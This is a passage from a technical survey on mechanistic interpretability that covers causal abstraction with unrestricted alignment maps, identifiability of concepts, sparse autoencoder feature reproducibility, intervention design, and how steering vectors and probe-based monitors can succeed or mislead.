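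They then applied the method to the Mary-and-John task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and that Pythia models of various sizes share another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but models in one family have similar architectures and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use. A stricter test would compare two models from one family that are known to solve a task differently.

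The method also requires a circuit to determine which components to alter, and different extractions can yield different circuits. Even perfect congruity would not identify the algorithm that the two networks share. For example, if two XOR networks both fit the same two algorithms, they could be equivalent to each other while it remained unclear which algorithm either one implements.

### A theorem about unrestricted alignment maps

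In the XOR searches, each variable of an algorithm corresponded to a neuron or a group of neurons. DAS allows more alignments, because it can rotate the activation first. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function φ. The swap has the same form as in DAS:

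h′ = φ⁻¹[(I − D)φ(b) + Dφ(s)].

They proved that some φ then gives a perfect match between *any* algorithm for a task and *any* network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
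3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some activation that would make the rest of the network rank that answer strictly first.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

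Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained MLP produced identical activations. The third assumption can fail in language models because there may be tokens that no activation would make the top prediction, but such tokens seem to be rare in practice.

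### Why the proof works

Suppose a task has four inputs and a layer has two coordinates. Because no two inputs share an activation, φ can map the activation for input 1 to the code (1, 1), the activation for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate then identifies the input, and therefore the value of every variable that any algorithm computes from it. The first coordinate can stand for the variable under test.

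Copying that variable from input 3 into input 2 produces the code (3, 2). No input has this code, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation that is not already in use. The code identifies both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's output after the swap. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network produce that output. A small change to that activation does not alter the output, so a region of activations around it also works. φ⁻¹ sends (3, 2) to an unused activation in that region, so the intervention succeeds.

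The map treats the other eleven mixed codes in the same way. To match a rival algorithm, we can keep the network and the codes and change only where the map sends the mixed codes. The map is then a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The argument extends to an infinite list of inputs, because any region of activations contains more points than any such list. The full proof builds such a map for each layer in turn.

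Every mixed code maps to an activation that the network does not produce on ordinary inputs, so the construction is an extreme case of the divergence that Grant and colleagues describe. Requiring patched activations to stay close to natural ones would not by itself prevent this construction. If some input already leads to the required answer, the map can send a mixed code to an unused activation arbitrarily close to that input's activation.

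The fifth assumption matters only when there is no swap. In that case φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out, so the network has to give the right answer by itself. When the base and the source differ, the map φ can supply the answer, so a network that cannot do a task can still have a high IIA for an algorithm that does it.

### Experiments with three kinds of map

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: an identity map, which can only select neurons; a linear map, the rotation used in DAS; and a nonlinear map, an invertible neural network. They made the nonlinear map more powerful by adding or widening its layers.

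They began with the hierarchical equality task on which Geiger and colleagues had first tested DAS. The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the nonlinear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the two variables depended on the map. The most powerful map also scored over 80 percent on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

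The third candidate algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50 percent with all three maps. Sutter and colleagues conclude that this apparent contradiction of the theorem arose because the nonlinear map was not powerful enough to use information that was present in the activations. The map reached an IIA above 99 percent on 1,000 training examples but could not get beyond 55 percent on the full training set of 1.28 million. The network had made the task harder by pushing together inputs that gave the same values for both equalities. In the third layer, the closest pairs of such inputs were about 45 times closer than the closest pairs with different values, compared with about twice as close in the input itself.

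Researchers can therefore still rule out some algorithms by using a limited nonlinear map. But the result depends on the map's capacity as well as on the network, so an algorithm ruled out with one map might fit with a more powerful one.

The language-model experiments used the Mary-and-John task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence repeats the names in the same order or reverses them. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the nonlinear map had an almost perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's IIA improved roughly as the model did and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

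### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network has no learned mechanism for the task, so its IIA shows what the map can achieve by itself. If a map scores 80 percent on random weights, a score of 80 percent on the trained network is not evidence that the network implements the proposed algorithm. Any study that uses a flexible map should report the untrained network's IIA as a baseline.

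However, subtracting the baseline does not measure exactly what the network contributes, because training can make information either easier or harder for the map to use. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters had lower IIAs than the same models with random weights.

A better test uses networks trained to carry out known algorithms. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to carry out "(p AND q) OR (q AND r)" and another to carry out "q AND (p OR r)", where p, q and r each state that two objects are equal. They then tested both formulas on each network. The two formulas always have the same value but different intermediate results.

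| Formula built into the network | Linear map, right formula | Linear map, wrong formula | Nonlinear map, wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | about 100% | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| q AND (p OR r) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the right formula in the layer where the researchers had planted it, while the nonlinear map fitted both formulas. Because the right answer was known, this is strong evidence that a high IIA with a flexible map does not identify an algorithm. It is weaker evidence that linear maps are reliable in general, because the training procedure had assigned each intermediate result to its own group of neurons, so a linear map was certain to be suitable.

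### Overfitting and unseen inputs

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the map in their proof amounts to an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that anyone can learn it from a sample or that a learned map will work on new inputs. An obvious response to the triviality objection is to require the map to generalise.

This requirement greatly changed the results for the language models. The original test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in training. When the researchers used separate sets of names, even the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so its earlier high score on random weights had evidently depended on familiar names. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

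Testing the map on new objects did not solve the problem in the small networks. Each object in these networks is a list of random numbers, so the test examples almost certainly contained objects absent from the map's training data. The nonlinear map still scored over 80 percent on untrained networks and still fitted the wrong formula in the trained ones, so it had presumably learned to compare objects instead of just memorising them. A map that has learned the task will generalise as well as one that has found the network's own algorithm.

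So failure on new inputs is a good reason to distrust a map's original score, but success doesn't rule out that the map, rather than the network, is computing the algorithm. The test with new names covered only one algorithm. A more informative test would check whether a rival algorithm, with a different intermediate variable, also generalises to new names in the trained model.

### What a linear map assumes

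The proof fails if φ is restricted to rotations, because a rotation cannot send each mixed code to an independently chosen point. A rotation of d coordinates has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, which is 120 for the 16-neuron layers of the equality network and 523,776 for the 1,024-dimensional activations of Pythia-410M. The restriction therefore leaves much more freedom in a language model. Sutter and colleagues found that even the linear map sometimes had an IIA above the model's own accuracy, so the map may also learn part of the task.

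The restriction is justified if networks store the relevant variables in linear subspaces, but an experiment that assumes this cannot also confirm it. When a linear map fails, the network may not use the variable, or it may encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate. Allowing nonlinear maps removes the second possibility but makes success uninformative, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

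The evidence for the assumption is mixed. The linear map improved during training as the model did, which Sutter and colleagues see as an intuitive reason to prefer it, though they say they cannot formalize the intuition. They also cite studies that found nonlinear encodings, including recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle is a less clear counterexample than it seems, because a linear map can swap the whole plane that contains it. Only a variable such as the position along the circle requires a nonlinear map.

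They recommend deciding case by case. Linear maps are reasonable where there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. Elsewhere, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem that earlier work on probes did not resolve. Restricting maps to linear ones also does not guarantee a unique answer. The 159 perfect mappings in the XOR network used only neurons and groups of neurons, a stricter limit than allowing any rotation, yet they supported two different algorithms.

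## Assumptions and tests that narrow the possible mechanisms

Limiting an alignment map to rotations is an assumption about how a network stores its variables. It rules out many explanations but can still leave more than one. Causal representation learning studies which assumptions leave only one explanation. Researchers in this field assume that hidden variables generated the data, then try to prove when the data are enough to recover those variables. Their results apply to language models if we treat activations as the data and concepts such as formality as the hidden variables.

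### Two Gaussian variables and a rotation

Suppose that the formality c₁ and the warmth c₂ of texts vary independently, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(c₁, c₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(c₁² + c₂²)/2).

This depends only on c₁² + c₂², the squared distance from the origin, which no rotation changes. Rotating by 45 degrees gives

y₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and y₂ = (c₂ − c₁)/√2,

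and these are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher who sees only activations can propose y₁ and y₂ as the hidden variables and fit the data exactly as well as with c₁ and c₂. More texts will never settle the matter. The choice still has consequences, because increasing y₁ makes a text both more formal and warmer.

Autoencoders have the same problem. An encoder r turns an activation h into a code, a decoder q rebuilds the activation from the code, and training reduces the error ‖h − q(r(h))‖². Joshi and colleagues point out that applying any invertible function to the code and undoing it in the decoder leaves the error unchanged. They also cite proofs from 1999 and 2019 that unsupervised methods cannot recover hidden variables without additional structure.

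Several kinds of structure would help in the Gaussian example. The table compares the original variables with the rotated ones.

| Additional structure | c₁ and c₂ | y₁ and y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable is 1 or −1 with equal probability | Independent | One is zero exactly when the other is not |
| Each variable is non-zero in only 10 percent of texts | 0.2 non-zero values per text | 0.38 non-zero values per text |
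| In a second set of texts, c₁ has variance 4 | Uncorrelated in both sets | Covariance of −1.5 in the second set |
| Pairs of texts differ only in c₁ | One value changes | Both values change |

The top row is an example of non-Gaussianity. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, relies on this property. It can recover hidden variables from a linear mixture if they are independent and at most one is Gaussian. In the sparse case, we have to assume that the true variables are those with the fewest non-zero values. A second set of texts (an "environment") helps only if it affects the variables differently. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated variables would still have been uncorrelated.

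In every row, the order and scale of the variables remain arbitrary. The scale is arbitrary because one can double a variable and halve the vector that represents it. Neither ambiguity mixes one concept with another, but someone still has to inspect the recovered variables to find out which one is formality.

### Recovering concepts from paired texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses differences between paired texts to obtain a guarantee for steering vectors, without requiring labels for which concepts differ. In one example, a text about a "pretty pink round matte frame" is paired with one about an "ugly grey round metallic frame". The texts differ in attractiveness, colour and texture, but not in shape or object.

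Let c be the list of all concept values, and suppose that the activation after the last layer is h = Ac, where A has one column for each concept. There may be far more concepts than coordinates in h, so c is generally not recoverable from h. Subtracting one activation from the other removes every concept that stays the same:

Δh = A_V Δc.

V is the set of concepts that change in some pairs, and A_V contains their columns. A sparse shift autoencoder encodes Δh as one number per concept in V and rebuilds Δh from those numbers with a linear decoder. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of non-zero values at or below β.

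The guarantee needs four assumptions:

1. The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
2. Different combinations of concept changes always produce different values of Δh. V can therefore contain no more concepts than h has coordinates.
3. The changes are varied enough that no weighted sum of them is zero in every pair.
4. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include, between them, changes in every other concept. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

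Without the limit on non-zero values, the first three assumptions lead only to a decoder of the form A_V L, where L can be any invertible matrix. Each learned vector could then change every concept in V, as in the Gaussian example. With the fourth assumption, and with β equal to the true average number of changes, L can only reorder and rescale the concepts, so each column of the decoder is a steering vector for a single concept.

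The proof works by counting non-zero learned values. Because L is invertible, we can match each learned value with a different concept that influences it. The learned value is non-zero whenever its concept changes, since changes of continuously varying sizes almost never cancel exactly. So the code has at least as many non-zero values, on average, as there are true changes. To keep that average within β, each learned value must be zero whenever its own concept stays the same. But every other concept changes in some of the cases where this one doesn't, so the learned value cannot depend on any of the others.

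For example, suppose half the pairs change only formality and half change only warmth, so β is 1. A code of (c₁ + c₂, c₂) has one non-zero value when formality changes and two when warmth changes. Its average is 1.5, which is over the limit.

The experiments depart from the theorem in several ways. Training limits the sum of absolute values instead of the count of non-zero values, because gradient descent can't handle a count. Nobody knows the true average number of changes in real texts. The codes in the language-model experiments had as many entries as the activation, rather than one for each varying concept.

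Joshi and colleagues measured how well the learned values correlated with known concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
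| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The gain is clearest in the dataset with two correlated concepts, where the theory predicts a gain. At most one concept changes in each pair, so the fourth assumption can hold even though the concepts tend to occur together. The gains on the four natural datasets are modest, and for refusal and biographies they are smaller than the reported spread in the scores. The probe, which was trained on labels, did better on all four natural datasets.

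A test of transfer gave more encouraging results. A vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while vectors from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines on those words. But when Joshi and colleagues made the code longer, steering became more accurate while the match with the labels fell substantially, so better steering does not always mean better recovery of concepts.

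### When two concepts always change together

If every pair that changes sentiment also changes topic, the fourth assumption fails. When the two change by unrelated amounts, almost any mixture of them has two non-zero values per pair, as the true concepts do. Limiting the number of non-zero values then doesn't distinguish the true concepts from the mixtures, and the rotation problem returns. If topic always changes by exactly twice as much as sentiment, the third assumption fails too. A single learned value with the vector A₁ + 2A₂ is then enough to represent both changes, and steering with that vector changes both concepts.

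Adding pairs that change only sentiment solves half of the problem. Let c₁ now be the change in sentiment and c₂ the change in topic. For any number a,

A₁c₁ + A₂c₂ = A₁(c₁ + ac₂) + (A₂ − aA₁)c₂.

The code (c₁ + ac₂, c₂) is as sparse as the true one on both kinds of pair. The sentiment vector is now correctly A₁, but the topic vector could be A₂ − aA₁ for any a, so steering the topic might also change the sentiment. Pairs that change only topic would force a to be zero.

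### Chosen concepts as affine subspaces

Researchers who care about only a few concepts don't need to identify every hidden variable. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) define a concept as one or more linear measurements of the hidden variables. The cases in which a concept has a given value then form an affine subspace, a flat set that need not pass through the origin. For example, the cases in which c₁ − c₂ equals 3 form a line or plane. The study's data are collections of texts selected according to the values of the chosen concepts. According to Joshi and colleagues' summary, such data identify the subspaces that represent these concepts up to a linear transformation. For a concept with several dimensions, the data determine the subspace but not the axes within it.

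Recovering the variables up to a linear transformation may be all that a researcher needs. In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues suggest that such a transformation doesn't harm a classifier, which can undo it, and that steering may need only the right subspace. Editing a particular piece of knowledge, however, requires the individual variables.

### Whether sparse autoencoders supply a unique set of features

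Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) encode single activations and need no pairs. They rebuild an activation as

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b,

where nearly all the numbers fᵢ are zero on any one input. A number fᵢ and its direction dᵢ together make up a latent, or learned feature, and m is the size of the SAE. ReLU SAEs pay a penalty for large values of fᵢ, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest. Many researchers hoped that a big enough SAE would find the features that the network itself uses.

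In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features are complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from one SAE into another. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43 percent) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so they carried information that the smallest SAE lacked.

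Leask and colleagues tested whether latents could be divided further by training a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of a large SAE. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 components. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into components for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time. This is good evidence that many latents are compounds. But the components explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and the experiment did not test whether GPT-2 itself combines these components.

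Sparsity can encourage such compounds. With three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every object, but two must be active for each object. Nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" require only one active latent per object, so sparsity favours them in a large SAE. The theorem about paired changes avoids this problem by allowing only one learned value per varying concept.

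Training the same SAE again with a different random seed can also change its features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30 percent of features recurred across seeds for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Leask and colleagues had found counterparts for 94 percent of latents between SAEs of equal size, but the two studies used different models, SAE sizes and matching rules. Paulo and Belrose also report that TopK SAEs depend more on the seed than ReLU SAEs do.

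Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations. About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent of them. The unstable features differed from run to run but together occupied much the same subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute this instability to the rotation problem. In artificial data with 100 known features, they confined 20 to a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a language model has this cause. Longer training did not remove the instability, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

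Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE's features will recur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2 percent of features matched under a strict rule. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent matched. They also prove that SAEs converge on the same features as training data grows, but the proof assumes identifiability.

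*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case for a unique set of features. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that the features are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the inputs cover every combination of K features in sufficient variety. It proves that any shorter list that describes all the activations exactly must use at least 2K features for some input. It also proves that the original is the only list of its length that describes them all exactly with at most K features per input.

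They then predict that SAEs of increasing size should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. In two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, about 70 percent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had counterparts in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components.

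These results conflict less directly with those of Leask and colleagues than they seem to. Peng and colleagues asked how many features of a small SAE survive in larger ones, whereas Leask and colleagues' 43 percent is the share of a larger SAE's features that are missing from a smaller one. Most of a small SAE's features can survive in a larger SAE that also has many features the small one lacks.

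The theorem's assumptions are also strong. Real texts do not contain every combination of features. For example, a text about jazz is always about music. Peng and colleagues show that the direction for jazz is therefore not unique, because one can subtract some of the music direction from it and compensate elsewhere. The example of sentiment and topic has the same ambiguity.

SAEs do not supply a unique set of features, although a substantial part of what they learn is reproducible. Reproducibility is only a partial test, because a method can make the same mistake on every run. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to the training method that makes SAEs with different seeds agree more closely, but closer agreement does not show that the network uses the features they learn. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the same directions each time it is run on the same data, whether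 or not the network uses them.

### Stating what an experiment can identify

Joshi and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers should name the estimand, the interventions they allow, and the equivalence class their evidence leaves unresolved. In the formality example, suppose the estimand is the average rise in the score and the allowed interventions are all vectors of length 5 at layer 16. Calling v "the formality direction" then means claiming that no other such vector is in its equivalence class. Reading the activations at later layers might split the class into smaller ones.

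Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers in a pilot study and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

Some researchers argue that interpretability should be judged by whether it helps with well-chosen practical tasks, whatever the true mechanism is. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task carries over to the real task only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test task but fail on the real one. This requirement seems right when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. It matters less for exploratory work, where a wrong guess does little harm.

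Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, chose ten published papers and checked them for statements of identifying assumptions. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a measure such as circuit faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section.

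The audits are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately, and a single person coded them. In the larger audit, two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found a section in the body of a paper. The coders agreed little on how far papers disclosed assumptions (kappa 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a performance measure for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

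Their proposal does not depend on these counts. They want the abstract to make clear whether a claim is causal and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list would include the assumption that patching does not activate parallel pathways. The list does not narrow the possible mechanisms by itself, and it could become a formality, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, but other researchers can use it to choose which experiment to try next.

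### An experiment that separates two hypotheses

When two explanations fit the results of every test so far, repeating those tests on more examples rarely helps to distinguish them. The researcher needs a case in which the explanations predict different outputs.

An ordinary input may be enough to distinguish two mechanisms. A model that matches its register to the intended reader and a model that copies the user's register will both write formally when a formal user asks for a letter to a judge. If the user makes the same request in slang, only the first model should still write formally.

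No input can separate the formulas "(p AND q) OR (q AND r)" and "q AND (p OR r)", because they always have the same value. An intervention can. Suppose a researcher has found a site that affects the answer. On one hypothesis, the site stores p AND q, and the network computes q AND r elsewhere. On the rival hypothesis, the site stores p OR r, and q reaches the output by another route. The researcher copies the whole activation at the site from a source run into a base run. With subscripts for source and base, the predictions are

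(pₛ AND qₛ) OR (q_b AND r_b) if the site stores p AND q,

q_b AND (pₛ OR rₛ) if the site stores p OR r.

| Base (p, q, r) | Source (p, q, r) | Site stores p AND q | Site stores p OR r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | True | True |
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | True | False |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | False | True |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | True | False |

The top row is useless for choosing between the hypotheses, and so are 44 of the 64 possible combinations of base and source. If the researcher tested all 64 and one hypothesis were exactly right, the other would still have an IIA of 69 percent. The researcher would do better to work out the 20 informative combinations in advance and concentrate on those.

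It also helps to include cases that differ in opposite directions. A patch that pushed every answer towards True would match "p AND q" in the row with base (0, 0, 0), but not in the row below it. The bottom row rules out the possibility that the site stores all three inputs and alone determines the answer. If it did, the patched network would always give the source's answer, which agrees with "p AND q" in every row except the last.

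Some hypotheses make different predictions only under a joint intervention. Suppose patching site A alone changes the answer from False to True, and so does patching site B alone. The network might return True if at least one site has changed, or only if exactly one has. Patching both sites would give True under the first hypothesis and False under the second.

A successful prediction rules out the rival hypothesis, but it can leave other alternatives that nobody has thought of. The patch might also have worked through a dormant pathway, and the clamping test can sometimes reveal this.

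### Random directions as controls

Suppose adding v raises the formality score by 0.45. Any disturbance of that size might have done the same, for instance by making the text stilted, which the classifier could mistake for formal. To test this, a researcher can add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and token positions, using the same prompts, random seeds and classifier. If v were just another random vector, the probability that it would have a larger effect than all of 99 others would be only 1 in 100.

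This rules out a general effect of disturbing the network, but the test is easy to pass. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to some effective direction would therefore have a stronger effect than nearly all random vectors, and a great many vectors meet that condition. Random controls cannot show that v is the only direction that works, or the one the network uses.

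Equal length is not always the right match, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Projecting out a random direction removes on average 1/4,096 of their variance. If projecting out v removes far more, the comparison should use directions with about the same variance as v. Gerasimov and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared the importance of stable and unstable SAE features, because the unstable ones were active less than half as often. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, and removing the stable ones still did much more damage.

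A learned direction needs a control trained in the same way. In Wang and Veitch's experiments, random heads seemed useless for editing until the edits were trained there too. A learned patch can also be compared with patching the whole state at the same site. An SAE can be compared with one trained on a network with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, few features recurred between runs, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects anything the network has learned.

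Random vectors also can't show whether v changes formality itself or something that accompanies it, such as sentence length. To test this, the researcher needs a vector that lengthens sentences without making them more formal, and a classifier that can distinguish formality from length.

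## What non-unique mechanisms mean for steering and monitoring models

How much non-uniqueness matters depends on whether people want to change a model's behaviour, predict its behaviour on new inputs, or monitor it for warning signs. For example, if a steering vector makes business emails more formal by lengthening the sentences, someone who only wants formal business emails may not mind. It matters more to someone who plans to use the vector on other kinds of text, where long sentences might not read as formal.

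### What each use requires

A researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour under conditions like those already tested needs only an intervention that works there, even if many other vectors would work equally well. For example, the trained edits at random attention heads worked well, although their success was hardly evidence about where the model stores truthfulness.

Prediction is more demanding, but it doesn't require a unique mechanism either. Suppose the evidence leaves ten possible mechanisms. If all ten imply that the vector will also work on legal letters, a researcher can rely on that without knowing which of the ten is right. If only some of them do, the researcher has to test the vector on legal letters or rule out some of the ten. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes a similar standard, affordance-based identifiability. This standard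 depends on which questions about interventions a researcher can answer using the representation, not on whether each coordinate matches a true hidden variable.

Monitoring requires a signal that accompanies the behaviour on ordinary inputs, but that signal need not cause the behaviour, so a direction that is good for monitoring can be useless for steering. LAION's *What is written in the activations* describes a speech model in which probes could detect the emotion in a voice from the activations. Adding the probes' directions to the activations ruined the speech. The word error rate rose from 0.094 to 1.14 at the lowest strength tried (it can exceed 1 because extra words count as errors). One setting appeared to succeed only because the models that scored the emotion gave extreme values to about 14 seconds of unintelligible audio.

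### Two vectors that pass the same tests

Suppose that a toy model's activation has two coordinates. The first, h₁, measures formality, and the second, h₂, measures how strongly the request calls for fiction. The later layers compute the formality of the reply as

y = h₁ − 3·ReLU(h₂ − 1).

The second term represents a part of the network that produces casual dialogue when h₂ is above 1. A researcher tests the vectors v = (2, 0) and v′ = (2, 1) on three business emails, and later uses them on a request for a scene in a story. The last two columns show how far the unsteered activation extends along each vector, the value a monitor would read.

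| Prompt | Activation | y, unsteered | y with v | y with v′ | Reading along v | Reading along v′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First email | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Second email | (0, −0.5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Third email | (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.34 |
| Scene for a story | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

Both vectors raise the formality of every email by exactly 2. On the story, v still raises it by 2, but v′ lowers it by 1. This is a dormant behavioural change, and no number of similar emails would have exposed it at this strength. Doubling the strength would have exposed it, because the first email then scores 5 with v and only 2 with v′.

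If the researcher classifies a reply as formal when the reading is above 0.3, both monitors give the correct result for all three emails, but the one based on v′ wrongly labels the story as formal, while the other does not.

Someone who knew that a later unit switches on at h₂ = 1 would know to test requests for fiction. That fact is a small part of a full explanation of the network, but it is enough to choose between the two vectors.

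### Vectors that act on answer letters

Changing the format of a question can expose a similar failure in real models. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions and then changed which letter stood for which answer. Their main dataset, NormBank, classifies behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer.

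They used contrastive activation addition on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. When they built the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They took the activations just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through each model, and added the vectors at the same place.

Consider a vector that should push the answer from "taboo" to "expected". If it makes C more probable, the model may now judge the behaviour differently, or it may simply favour the letter C. To separate these possibilities, the researchers kept the vector and relabelled the options, for example with A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. If ΔA, ΔB and ΔC are the changes in the letters' log probabilities, then

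meaning effect = ΔA − ΔB and letter effect = ΔC − ΔA.

With the original labels, the letter effect and the meaning effect are the same quantity. It averaged 4.63 after the researchers subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length, so steering multiplied the odds of the target answer about a hundredfold. With the five other labellings, the letter effect stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the meaning effect ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

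The vectors probably also carried some meaning. Suppose a vector acted only on letters, raising one as much as it lowered another and leaving the third alone. Its meaning effect would average zero over the three labellings that swap two labels, and about −1.5 over the two that move all three. The observed averages were both higher, at 0.92 and −0.65.

In a larger test, Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, which gave 108 versions of each question. The letter effect in the table counts X and 1 as A, and so on. The row effect measures whether steering favours whichever option is in the target's original row. These figures are not corrected for the effect of random vectors.

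| Model | Meaning effect | Letter effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Steering therefore favoured the option's label more than its position on the page in every model, and more than its meaning in every model except Qwen. Much of the effect depended on which labels were used. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

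The letter effect fell by 98 percent when the researchers took the vectors from the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared. A component with 15.4 percent of each vector's squared length produced 96.3 percent of the letter effect, and the remainder produced 1.0 percent. But removing that component did not increase the meaning effect, so the vectors were not good directions for social judgement with letter noise added.

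On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the letter effect was again larger in every model except Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the meaning effect was larger on average under all five new labellings. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that which effect is larger depends on the task and the way of testing. It may instead depend on the layer steered. On Social Chemistry 101 they steered three of the four models about halfway through their layers, and at that depth the meaning effect was slightly larger on NormBank too.

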